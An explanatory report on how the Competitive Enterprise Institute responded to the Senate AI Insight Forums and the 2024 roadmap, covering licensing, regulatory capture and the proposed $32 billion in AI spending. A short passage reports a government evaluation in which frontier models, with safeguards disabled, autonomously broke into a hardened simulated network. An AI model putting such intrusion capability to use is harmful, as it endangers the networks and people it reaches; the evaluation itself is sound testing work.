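# The Competitive Enterprise Institute's response to the Senate AI Insight Forums and the 2024 AI roadmap

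## The Senate's AI initiative and the Competitive Enterprise Institute

In 2023 and 2024 four United States senators tried to give the Senate a common policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Their leader was Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat who, as majority leader, largely controlled what came to a vote. The others were Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Schumer announced the effort's aims in June 2023 and called them the SAFE Innovation framework. That autumn the four senators, who called themselves the AI Working Group, held nine closed meetings with outside experts, the AI Insight Forums. On 15 May 2024 they published a 31-page roadmap advising Senate committees on what to legislate and what to fund. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, commented on the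 effort from outside.

Fred Smith Jr. founded the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) in 1984. According to CEI's *Our Mission*, its purpose is to reform America's "unaccountable regulatory state". It does this through research, advocacy to lawmakers and agencies, and lawsuits, and takes no government grants. On AI, it holds that markets should try out a new technology before officials write rules for it. In an invitation to a lunch in February 2024, CEI contrasted "market discovery and development" with a "top-down, precautionary approach" and warned that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI might prove disastrous. Three of its staff wrote on the subject. Jessica Melugin directed CEI's Center for Technology & Innovation, and according to CEI her research there also covered antitrust and online privacy. James Broughel, an economist and senior fellow, wrote a paper on AI governance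 (Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*) and a column for Forbes. Wayne Crews was the Fred L. Smith Fellow in Regulatory Studies, according to a biography from the Committee on House Administration (2024), and the author of *Ten Thousand Commandments*, an annual survey of federal regulation. Melugin and Broughel have since left those posts. Crews was still writing about federal AI policy for CEI in March 2026.

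### The SAFE Innovation framework

Schumer presented the framework on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a national security think tank in Washington. Its five aims, according to the prepared text in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, are security, accountability, foundations, explainability and innovation.

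Schumer put innovation first, calling it the "north star". On this, he asked how much the federal government should intervene through taxes and spending. He then asked, as a free-market group might, whether the government needed to intervene at all or could leave development to the private sector.

Security meant both keeping hostile states and criminal groups from using AI dangerously and protecting workers whose jobs AI might take. Schumer compared the danger to workers with globalization, which he said had made the country richer while Congress did too little, too late, for the towns that lost their factories. Accountability covered companies that might use AI to track children, exploit people with addictions or screen job applicants unfairly, as well as the use of artists' and writers' work without credit or payment. "Foundations" referred to democracy, and Schumer's most immediate worry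 was that campaigns in the 2024 election might circulate fabricated but believable footage of their opponents.

Schumer admitted that explainability, meaning that users should be able to learn why a system gave one answer and not another, was the hardest of the five. He did not want to force companies to publish their algorithms, which he regarded as their most valuable intellectual property, but he did want to require them to build a way to explain answers in plain terms. He also conceded that even experts often cannot say why a system produces what it does, so he was proposing a legal duty that nobody yet knew how to meet. He left the solution to the companies and the experts.

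Schumer's argument for government action on all five aims was that companies may not adopt safeguards on their own, "certainly not if their competitors won't be forced to do so." Safeguards put a firm at a disadvantage against rivals that skip them, so voluntary restraint tends to erode, and only government can bind every firm at once. Anyone who wants Congress to hold back has to answer this argument. The speech set out aims but proposed no agency, no penalty and no test for deciding which systems a law should cover.

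The second half of the speech was about procedure. In an ordinary committee hearing, witnesses read opening statements and each senator then gets five minutes for questions, often on a different subject from the previous senator's. Schumer thought this was too slow for a technology that would have changed by the time Congress acted. He also thought it unsuited to a field with almost no legislative history, where even experts were unsure what lawmakers should ask. He wanted the experts around one table, debating each other and "doing years of work in a matter of months" (CSIS, 2023). Committees would still hold hearings and write the bills.

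### How the forums worked

The speech listed ten subjects. The organisers covered copyright in the session on transparency, so there were nine forums, held over six days. The numbers below are counts of the names in the appendix to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*.

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Names listed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Inaugural forum | 31 |
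| 24 October | Supporting US innovation in AI | 21 |
| 1 November | AI and the workforce | 15 |
| 1 November | High-impact uses of AI | 16 |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
| 6 December | Safeguarding against AI risks | 17 |
| 6 December | National security | 21 |

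That makes 174 entries for 169 people, because five attended twice. News reports gave a lower figure for the first forum, with Michigan Public (2023) counting 22 experts. The gap is probably due to organisations that brought a second person, as Meta did with Mark Zuckerberg and Nick Clegg.

Attendance was by invitation, and the four senators moderated. At the first forum, each guest spoke for three minutes at a time over several rounds, and the other senators in the room could not ask questions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation after forum* (2023). Later sessions were shorter and looser. The sixth, on privacy and liability, had two one-hour parts, the first led by Schumer and Young, according to Schumer's *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023). At the eighth, Schumer gave seventeen people thirty seconds each to state their "p(doom)",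 the probability they put on an AI catastrophe, and a matching "p(hope)". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected that the threat was a decision to make, not a probability to forecast.

*US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running account for the news site Tech Policy Press, is the fullest outside record of the forums. More than 65 of the 100 senators came to the first forum. Only two besides the hosts attended the eighth, and five came to the ninth. The guest lists became more balanced for a while. About sixty per cent of the guests at the first forum were well-known figures from large technology companies; over the first six forums, industry supplied 44 of 108 guests, civil society nearly forty and universities fourteen. The national security forum was less balanced, with two civil liberties groups and one union among its 21 guests. Time was short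 throughout, and Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant who attended the fourth forum, told Miller that two hours for sixteen people left no chance to speak again about discrimination in lending.

Nobody from CEI appears on the attendee list, but people from other groups that favour lighter regulation do. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, Kara Frederick of the Heritage Foundation and Ari Cohn of TechFreedom attended the forum on elections. Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute attended the one on the workforce, and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation attended the one on transparency. So senators did hear a case for restraint. Huddleston, for example, told Miller that existing laws "did not disappear just when artificial intelligence became part of the process". The list does not show whether CEI sought a seat or turned one down, and with about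 170 places for the whole country, its absence is weak evidence that it was snubbed.

### The objections to secrecy

The organisers kept the press and public out, and members of both parties complained before the first session had ended. The three senators who complained loudest did not all have the same objection.

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked why reporters could not attend and called closed sessions for "tech giants" a "terrible precedent" for writing laws. She also complained that senators were "sitting there" and asking no questions while the companies got "special treatment" (Fortune, 2023). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, objected more to the guest list. He rejected the idea that Congress should take advice on regulation from "the biggest monopolists in the world", and spent the day talking to reporters outside the room. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican,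 thanked Schumer for organising the event but said Congress had always done its business "in the sunshine". This was an overstatement, since senators had attended a classified briefing on AI that summer. However, that briefing was closed to protect military secrets, a reason that did not apply to the first forum.

Schumer defended the private format as a way to encourage candour. Before the series began he said he wanted experts talking to one another while senators and their staff "just listen", as VentureBeat reported, and on the day he said he wanted the conversation "unvarnished". This defence has some merit. Miller's sources described an argument at the fourth forum between the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, and a labour leader who said that police and employers use such tools against protesters and workers. The sources thought the format had let people speak more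 freely than they would at a hearing. Candour answers Warren and Blackburn's complaints but not Hawley's, which would have applied even if the forums had been filmed. Schumer also said that the public would get to see some of the later forums, yet Miller, writing after the last one, described the whole series as private.

Schumer's office released his opening remarks, and the roadmap's appendix links to the guests' written statements. Those statements record what guests had prepared to say, but not how well their arguments held up when someone disagreed. At the eighth forum, for instance, participants discussed "regulatory capture", here the suspicion that companies such as OpenAI want regulation because it would keep smaller rivals out. Free-market critics of AI law rely heavily on that suspicion. Attendees told Miller that the group quickly dismissed it, but an outsider cannot tell on what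 grounds or whether they were good ones.

The best-known result of the forums has the same problem. After the first session, Schumer announced that he had asked everyone whether government needed to play a role "in regulating AI", and that "every single person raised their hands" (Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). Eight months later, the four senators wrote more mildly in the roadmap that all had agreed government had an important role in "fostering AI innovation while establishing appropriate guardrails". Someone who wanted a new federal regulator could agree with either version, and so could someone who wanted only research grants and the enforcement of existing law. A show of hands on such a broad question, taken in front of the majority leader, does little to settle which rules to write.

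No CEI statement about the forums' closed sessions has come to light. The objection to them came from senators, most of whom wanted tougher treatment of the technology companies. CEI also distrusts deals between large firms and government, but that alone does not show that it shared the objection.

### What kind of document the roadmap was

When the last forum ended, Rounds told reporters that it was time for the committees "to actually step in". Schumer had been promising legislation within months, but the roadmap released a little over five months later offered only advice.

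The roadmap contains no legislative text, and the Washington Times (2024) noted the day it came out that it "does not propose specific legislation itself". The four senators encourage committees to consider, explore, review, or develop a framework. Nothing in the roadmap bound a company or an agency, and no committee had to take up any part of it. The senators did name bills that colleagues had already introduced. For example, they wrote approvingly of one that would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics record how automation affects jobs. They also asked committees to make clear that small businesses could spend certain federally backed loans on software. The senators said they aimed to complement the committees because AI does not fall under any single committee's jurisdiction. Because the majority leader's name was on the roadmap, committee chairs could still learn from it which AI bills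 might get time on the Senate floor.

The roadmap's chapters follow the forums closely. The senators recommended retraining workers and easing immigration for highly skilled scientists and engineers. They wanted existing consumer protection and civil rights law to apply to AI in areas such as housing, finance and health care, and asked committees to look for gaps. They supported a comprehensive federal privacy law, legislation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, labels for synthetic election content, and consideration of a ban on "social scoring", the rating of citizens by their behaviour. The roadmap also covers copyright, legal liability, self-driving vehicles, export controls and artificial general intelligence, a term the senators admitted had no agreed definition. They requested a report from the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, identifying federal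 statutes and regulations that affect AI innovation, a subject close to Crews's own work. The chapters on testing and risk, and a spending target of $32 billion a year, drew most of the argument that followed.

Much of the early criticism of the roadmap was about its vagueness. Within ten days of the roadmap's publication, Frazier (2024) recorded complaints about its lack of detail in *The Road to Regulating AI*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute had a similar complaint, judging by the title of its article, *Senate AI Working Group’s Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, but it also called the roadmap "a step forward".

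## CEI's case against AI licensing and a new regulator

CEI had been arguing against AI licensing for a year before it called the roadmap a step forward. Melugin set out its objections on 16 May 2023, five weeks before Schumer announced the SAFE Innovation framework. She was responding to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, discussed how a new federal agency might license AI programs. Under such licensing, developers would need government permission before building or releasing certain systems. According to the law firm Pillsbury, senators from both parties supported a new agency, including Democrat Richard Durbin and Republican Lindsey Graham.

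### Melugin's objections

Melugin's statement, which CEI published the same day, is fewer than two hundred words long. She said industry leaders like and often request regulation that "keeps up-and-coming competitors at bay". She did not explain how, but the mechanism is familiar in economics. A licence brings costs that depend little on a firm's size, such as lawyers, safety tests and staff to deal with the agency. A company with billions in revenue can absorb these costs, but a start-up may not be able to, so the large company can gain an advantage even though it pays too. Economists call the pursuit of such advantages rent-seeking, which means using government rules or money to gain income or protection from competitors without producing anything of more value. Melugin predicted that AI regulation would bring rent-seeking, along with "crony capitalism and political motives".

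She also said the members of Congress at the hearing had "absolutely no idea" how the technology worked. In her view, nobody in government could foresee AI's problems well enough to prevent them with "one-size-fits-all" rules and licences. That would take an all-knowing ruler, and nobody in Congress or a federal agency fits that description. She expected technology to outpace the rules and private companies to deal with problems "better and faster".

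Melugin appealed to "regulatory history" without citing an episode from it. Her claim about markets is the most open to challenge. A customer who gets bad answers from a chatbot can switch to another, which gives the company a reason to improve. But if a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital cannot switch, because it was never the developer's customer. A lawsuit might give the developer some reason to improve, provided that the hospital can trace the harm. Schumer's argument that firms drop safeguards when their rivals skip them applies to the same cases, and CEI has no known reply to it.

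### The framework and the first forum

CEI said little about the SAFE Innovation framework. Broughel listed it in his paper on AI governance, alongside a plan by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal and a bill for an AI commission, and warned of hasty regulation. He partly blamed the technology industry's "relative inexperience in the realm of public policy". This conflicts somewhat with Melugin's account, in which executives who ask for rules know what they are doing. The two accounts could describe different companies, but a company that asks for a bad rule out of inexperience is not rent-seeking.

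The R Street Institute, another think tank, made a fuller free-market critique of the framework than CEI did. It argued in June 2023 that Schumer was wrong to fear a "total free for all", because federal agencies already had powers over AI in their own fields and courts could apply product liability and negligence law. It also thought that requiring AI to be fully explainable before launch would delay products for the sake of a standard no developer could meet. R Street correctly predicted that Congress was unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI act or create a new agency in the near term.

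CEI responded to the first Insight Forum, in September 2023, and shared the senators' objection to holding it behind closed doors. CEI's *DC Politicians Roll Out The Red Carpet For Big Tech* argued that meetings in the public interest would not take place in "dimly-lit rooms away from the public gaze". CEI worried more about the warmth between Schumer and the executives. It thought he was offering technology companies a welcome in Washington as long as they let politicians have the final word over their industry.

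Its main evidence came from a Senate hearing that week, where Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called for AI licences and an independent regulator. According to CEI, Hawley and Blumenthal unveiled a "remarkably similar" plan the same day. CEI took this as a sign of an alliance between corporate America and the political elite. The plan did resemble Smith's proposal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body as the first of the plan's five pillars. The regulator would have had the power to audit certain systems for harms before granting a licence.

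The alliance is harder to establish. Altman and several senators had discussed licensing publicly four months earlier, so Smith and the two senators could have arrived at similar plans independently. The timing is also less striking than CEI suggested, since the law firm Mintz (2023) described the plan as "recently announced" when the senators explained it at that week's hearings. Hawley was also an odd ally for the companies, since he called the forum a "giant cocktail party for big tech".

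CEI made a stronger argument when it asked what a new agency would be good at. It wanted evidence that one body could handle problems as different as election interference and hiring discrimination. Would the agency oversee self-driving cars better than the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or medical AI better than the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)? Supporters of a single regulator need to answer that, because those agencies already employ people who know how cars crash and how medical devices fail.

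Broughel's harshest criticism was of President Biden's executive order on AI, which he called "the biggest policy mistake of my lifetime". CEI's *AI Not Science Fiction and Can Wreck Our Lives* repeats the remark. By 2024, CEI therefore had reason to expect that it would dislike the roadmap.

### What CEI welcomed in the roadmap

The article the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) published a week after the roadmap was milder than anything it had previously written about the Senate's work. CEI's post has no byline and refers readers to Forbes for the full text. Broughel probably wrote it, since he has a Forbes column, but his authorship is not confirmed.

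Adam Thierer, an analyst at R Street, observed that the senators had largely avoided a broad AI agency and mandatory licensing and auditing schemes. On that basis, CEI called the shift away from preemptive regulation, meaning rules a developer must satisfy before any harm has occurred, "a positive development". But it still saw "profound uncertainty and lack of consensus" on the basic question of how to govern AI.

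*Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (Thierer, 2024) went further than the roadmap by asking Congress for a "learning period moratorium" on new AI agencies, licensing systems and liability schemes. The moratorium would also override conflicting state laws. Thierer testified three weeks after the roadmap came out, before a committee chaired by Heinrich, one of the four senators who wrote it. The moratorium was Thierer's proposal, and CEI had cited him only for his description of what the senators wrote.

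That description is accurate but incomplete. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group recommended neither a general AI regulator nor a licence. The senators relied mainly on existing law, and added that an opaque automated system may be unacceptable where a law requires a clear understanding of how the system works. Committees that found gaps could draft language giving regulators access to the information they need and, "if necessary", placing case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses. For medical AI, the senators looked to the Department of Health and Human Services and the FDA, much as CEI's question the previous September had implied they should.

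The senators had heard several proposals for deciding which dangerous systems the law should cover. One was to measure the computation used in training or the number of parameters, a model's adjustable values. Another was to sort systems by use. The senators preferred a "capabilities-focused risk-based approach", which depends on what a system can do, such as helping someone make a pathogen. A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely than a computation threshold but requires building a test. Computation is easy to check, though a threshold based on it goes out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less. The senators accepted that capability tests might fall short and suggested substitute measures for the meantime.

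The word "largely" in CEI's summary is important because the senators also asked committees to specify "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation", meaning a compulsory test before release. Such a requirement would be a form of preemptive regulation, though the senators postponed the decision on whether to impose it. Not every free-market reader was alarmed, and *Senate's AI Roadmap Released*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, called the roadmap more sensible than the European Union's AI Act.

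The chapter on national security went further. The senators wanted a framework for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. They cited as an example the Energy Department's handling of Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. A government that classifies an AI system decides who may possess it, which is stricter than most licences. The proposal would affect few systems, but it is hard to call it a retreat from preemptive regulation.

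The senators also supported funding for federal testing, including at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. The new name moved away from the roadmap's language of risk, but the federal government still had a body to test models.

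### The case for enforceable rules

Most of the reaction to the roadmap came from people who, unlike CEI, wanted more regulation. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected the responses, most of them critical, though IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, was among the exceptions. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, said that the senators' proposals were "no substitute for enforceable law". They wanted companies to show that products are safe before releasing them. Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy's campaign for laws against catastrophic risks, said in the group's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that the roadmap had "no destination".

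AI Now and CEI disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. If regulators act only after harm, they or the victims must show what went wrong, and the company has most of the evidence. A rule that requires proof of safety first makes the company produce that evidence before it can sell the product. Such a rule also delays harmless products, and this loss is easy to overlook because nobody sees the benefits people missed during the delay. How much delay is justified depends on how bad the worst outcomes are and whether anyone could repair them. Melugin's confidence that markets will correct mistakes makes most sense where the mistakes are small enough to learn from.

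Public Knowledge, a consumer group, shared Melugin's worry that senators knew too little about AI, but it favours an expert digital regulator. Its president, Chris Lewis, said that a "baseline of knowledge is critical to avoid policy mistakes", and hoped the forums had given senators one. Melugin's remark about the senators' ignorance could justify leaving AI alone, but it could also justify handing the details to a permanent staff of specialists, as Congress did with medicines and aircraft. Only her stronger claim, that no official could anticipate the problems, counts against a specialist agency.

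CEI opposed both licensing and a new regulator, but it is possible to reject the first and support the second. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) calls licensing impractical and anti-competitive, which is close to CEI's view, and then argues for a dedicated regulator that would write and enforce standards. A licence keeps a company out of the market until an official approves it, whereas standards let any company enter and penalise those that break them. Standards also cost money to meet, so they still favour large firms, but they protect incumbents less than licensing does.

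CEI's best argument against a new agency is that existing agencies already cover AI in their own fields. This works for cars and medical devices, but less well for a general-purpose model that thousands of businesses use. In a later article arguing for a federal AI law, Brookings proposed limiting standards to three dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. Neither the FDA nor the highway safety agency was set up to examine a general model for these dangers. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, replied for the other side that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models, the most capable ones. Both arguments can be right, because a bank's regulator can control how the bank uses a model but has little say over what the developer releases to everyone else.

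The later Brookings article also gives a reason to doubt that the absence of a law will keep government out. It says the Trump administration used "unfettered, opaque" export control powers as a "kill switch" in an episode involving Mythos and Fable, two models made by the AI company Anthropic. If so, a developer can face the equivalent of a licensing decision without any published test to meet. That is close to the arbitrary power CEI was set up to fight, and a narrow statute might restrain it. CEI has no known statement on this argument. While still at CEI, Melugin returned to Hawley's proposals in an interview with the radio programme Chicago's Morning Answer, and said that Hawley's concerns were real but his reliance on government was wrong.

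### Do companies ask for rules to protect themselves?

Executives at the first forum had already "loosely endorsed" regulation, according to Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*. Elon Musk said the industry needed a referee and thought a new agency was likely. Krishna, IBM's chief executive, opposed licences, while other companies favoured them. IBM is a long-established technology company, so if licences simply protected incumbents, he would have had reason to support them. Either he expected other firms to benefit or he had other reasons for his opposition.

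The same dispute returned on a larger scale in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a law for frontier labs. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Labs would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Melugin made a similar charge in 2023, but CEI has no known statement on Amodei's plan.

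Sacks could be right about the motive, but a company's support for regulation is poor evidence of it. A company might ask for regulation because it wants to shut out rivals, because it believes its products are dangerous and cannot slow down alone, which is the situation Schumer described in 2023, or because it expects regulation anyway and wants to help draft it. Companies with any of these motives would say much the same in public, so it is hard to infer the motive from the request. Opposition to rules is no better as evidence, because a firm can also profit from their absence.

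The details of a proposal are more informative, because they show whom it would burden. Testing and resident evaluators are fixed costs that favour rich companies, although Amodei's plan covers only frontier labs and would spare most start-ups. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-protection, because it would first delay whichever lab had the strongest model, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. But a leading lab might still welcome a delay if it stopped challengers from using their own new models to catch up. Much would depend on how the law defined a frontier lab and who could change that definition.

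Proving that a company proposed a rule for selfish reasons would not show that the rule is bad. A seatbelt maker profits from a seatbelt law, and the belts still save lives. CEI's argument is stronger when it rests on whether the rule would keep competitors from entering the market, which legislators can test by looking at compliance costs and exemptions, whatever the company's motive.

Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, argued instead that AI leaders should find their own solutions rather than pass the problem to politicians. This would avoid regulatory capture because no regulator would be involved. But a voluntary slowdown works only if every serious rival joins it, and competitors who agree to hold back products risk antitrust action.

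The president could also veto any new AI bill. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) reported that the two chambers had dozens of AI bills that September. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written after the midterm elections, Londono (2026) said that members wanted heavy-handed rules but faced a possible veto from an administration committed to a light touch. He thought this might produce a modest law aimed at core concerns.

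### What officials can and cannot know

Melugin's doubts about official competence are easier to test in 2026 than they were in 2023, because governments have since built teams that study AI models directly. On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, an evaluation of two OpenAI models. The institute had built a hardened simulation of a company network with no deliberate way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The result does not show that the models could break into a well-guarded company, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

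It does show that public employees can understand this technology well enough to measure it and report the flaws in their own test. That counts against the idea that officials must be as confused as Melugin found the senators. She was talking about American politicians and regulators, but nothing about the work is specific to Britain.

Writing a rule takes different skills from testing a model. The institute could establish that a model breaks into a network, but it did not have to decide how much risk justifies holding back a product that also helps defenders find weaknesses, or how to respond to a similar model from another country. Those decisions involve trade-offs between different people's interests and attract the lobbying that CEI warned about, so a regulator can make a poor choice even with evidence from an excellent laboratory.

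The results also support Melugin's point about speed. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. By December two models had beaten its hardest one. A law that used the April test as its danger threshold would have been out of date within eight months, less time than most bills take to get through committee. The senators had tried to allow for this in the roadmap by asking for a risk regime with regular updates. Congress seldom revises a statute every few months, so the updating would most likely fall to an agency with discretion to change the tests. CEI distrusts such discretion, but a fixed rule would leave companies meeting tests that no longer measured the danger.

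## The proposed $32 billion a year in federal AI spending

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group was more specific about spending than about regulation. It wanted the federal government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence "as soon as possible". It took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which was led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and issued its final report in 2021.

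Congress could not easily find this much money in its regular budget because spending caps applied to fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The senators therefore asked the Appropriations Committee to help draft emergency appropriations, which are exempt from those caps. Schumer knew the method well, having been a key architect of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided similar funding for semiconductor factories and research, as Ambrose (2024) noted in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge*, an article for the American Institute of Physics.

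The Associated Press story *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* (Jalonick, 2024) misreported the $32 billion as a total for the next three years. That would be less than $11 billion a year, a third of what the senators asked for. The roadmap calls for $32 billion "per year", as Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024) reported the same day.

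### How large an increase it was

The NSCAI estimated that federal agencies spent about $1 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2020. It proposed that Congress double the amount every year, reaching $32 billion in 2026 after five doublings.

According to Ambrose, the federal government spent about $3 billion on AI in fiscal 2023, of which $1.8 billion was for "core" AI work. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, counts a project as core if its main emphasis is AI. The rest is "crosscut" spending on projects mainly about something else. The proposed $32 billion a year was roughly eleven times total spending and almost eighteen times core spending.

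The commission's schedule implied $4 billion in 2023, so on the broader count the government was only about a quarter short that year. The later steps were much harder, since the last doubling would have required Congress to add $16 billion in a single year, five times what the government spent on this research in 2023.

The roadmap's list of priorities for the emergency money was also wider than AI research. These were the main ones outside defence:

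| Recipient | Proposed use |
|---|---|
| Science agencies, including the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health and NASA | A joint research effort, with data prepared for AI and work on transparency, privacy and security |
| NSF, Energy Department laboratories and regional technology hubs | Parts of the CHIPS and Science Act that Congress had not fully funded |
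| Commerce, Energy and Defense Departments and NSF | Research on designing and making advanced AI chips |
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | Computing power and data for researchers |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | AI testing, the US AI Safety Institute and overdue building maintenance |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Staff and software for enforcing export controls |
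| Local election offices | Cybersecurity and preparation for AI |
| Federal agencies generally | Newer computer systems, and AI tools to find inefficiencies in federal law and procurement |

The senators did not divide the $32 billion among these items. The list includes repairs to a NIST building, which are not AI research, so comparing the target with past research spending somewhat overstates the increase in research. Defence spending would have been extra, and Schumer told reporters he expected it to be "probably about as large", which would have brought the total to about $64 billion a year.

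### What CEI said about the money

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) is not known to have commented on the $32 billion. Its post on the roadmap listed federal investment in AI research among the senators' recommendations without praising or criticising it. The post is weak evidence of approval, since the full Forbes article may say more.

Crews had objected to federal AI funding in general about six weeks before the roadmap, in CEI's *This model AI legislation would regulate government instead of the private sector*. He called the scale of government funding and subsidies perhaps the most important consideration in AI policy and "the least discussed". He thought misuse of AI by government was arguably a more urgent problem than misuse by companies, because companies face liability and lawsuits. He proposed a model law that would limit how agencies use AI and prohibit government funding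 of private AI projects.

Such a ban would have removed much of the senators' list, including any chip research carried out with manufacturers. It would not have affected spending on NIST's buildings or the export control bureau's software. It is less clear whether the ban would have covered university research, because many American universities are private institutions whose results anyone can use. Crews's model law predates the roadmap, so he did not apply it to the senators' proposals.

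The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a separate group, did criticise the spending plan directly. Londoño (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and the Unanswered in Sen. Schumer’s AI Roadmap*, called the plan industrial policy, a government attempt to steer investment towards chosen industries, and said such policies had failed repeatedly. He wanted Congress to restore full expensing instead, a tax rule that lets a company deduct the whole cost of its research in the year it spends the money, so the company picks the projects. He accepted some of the spending, such as that on newer government computer systems, because it might save taxpayers money later.

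Full expensing avoids the problem of officials choosing projects badly. But it only makes research cheaper for companies that already expect to profit from it, and does nothing for research that no company wants to pay for.

### Should government pay for AI research?

The main economic argument for public funding is that research has spillovers, benefits that go to people who did not pay for it. Suppose a better way to detect errors in AI systems would cost a company $10 million to develop and earn it $6 million, while rivals, universities and the public would gain another $20 million. The company will not do the work, although society would come out $16 million ahead. According to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, this is why companies spend too little on subjects such as privacy, cybersecurity and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

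The history of the field partly supports this. Federal agencies paid for early AI programs in the 1950s and 1960s. According to *AI innovation*, an Atlantic Council paper (deBlanc-Knowles and Pan, 2026), deep learning and reinforcement learning, the techniques behind today's models, came out of federally funded university laboratories.

Opponents worry that public money displaces private money. CSIS replied that the two are complements, because government funds early ideas that companies then develop. This describes the past fairly, but it does not show what another $29 billion a year would do now that American companies invest heavily themselves, with private AI investment in the United States passing $109 billion in 2024. Experienced researchers and advanced chips are scarce in the short run, so a government that multiplied its budget elevenfold within a few years would partly be outbidding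 companies for them. A slower increase would give universities time to train more researchers. Displacement is also less of a concern in work that companies neglect, where the argument from spillovers is strongest.

Politics can also distort the choice of projects. The senators wanted all 50 states to be able to take part in AI research, and they wanted more money for regional technology hubs. Spreading funds this way might uncover talent that the big laboratories overlook. It also makes it easier to win votes in the Senate, where every state has two members, but a programme designed to reach every state may not fund the best research.

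Supporters of the roadmap mostly talked about national advantage. Rounds told Jalonick that the money would "pay dividends for the taxpayers", and mentioned cures for some cancers. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, welcomed the investment as a way for the United States to safeguard its lead, and contrasted it with Europe's stricter regulation. But in the centre's response, *The Senate’s AI Roadmap Sets America on the Right Course*, Omaar added that better AI would not be enough and the country also needed a plan for adopting it. Census figures that deBlanc-Knowles and Pan cite suggest this concern was reasonable. They show that 38 per cent of the information sector used AI, but only 13 per cent of manufacturing and 8 per cent of transport, a gap that more research spending would do little to close.

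The directors of AI Now, which wanted stricter regulation than CEI did, worried instead that the $32 billion could further consolidate power in "AI infrastructure providers", as they told Miller and Hendrix. A university that wins a grant for AI research has to spend much of it on chips or rented computing, which a few large companies sell. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also feared that taxpayers would subsidise the wealthiest companies.

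Without public money, though, academics are further behind. Those who have any AI chips typically have one to eight, while industry researchers may have thousands. Government could build its own computing centres and rent less from cloud companies, but it would still have to buy the chips. AI Now asked for assurances that the money would not entrench these firms, but it did not ask Congress to drop the investment.

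### What became of the proposal

Republicans won the presidency and the Senate in November 2024, and Schumer lost control of the Senate's schedule. Andrew Lokay, an analyst at Beacon Policy Advisors, said the $32 billion "might be a tough sell" if the new majority wanted broad spending cuts, according to Roll Call's *Schumer’s AI road map might take GOP detour*. He thought AI money for defence had better prospects.

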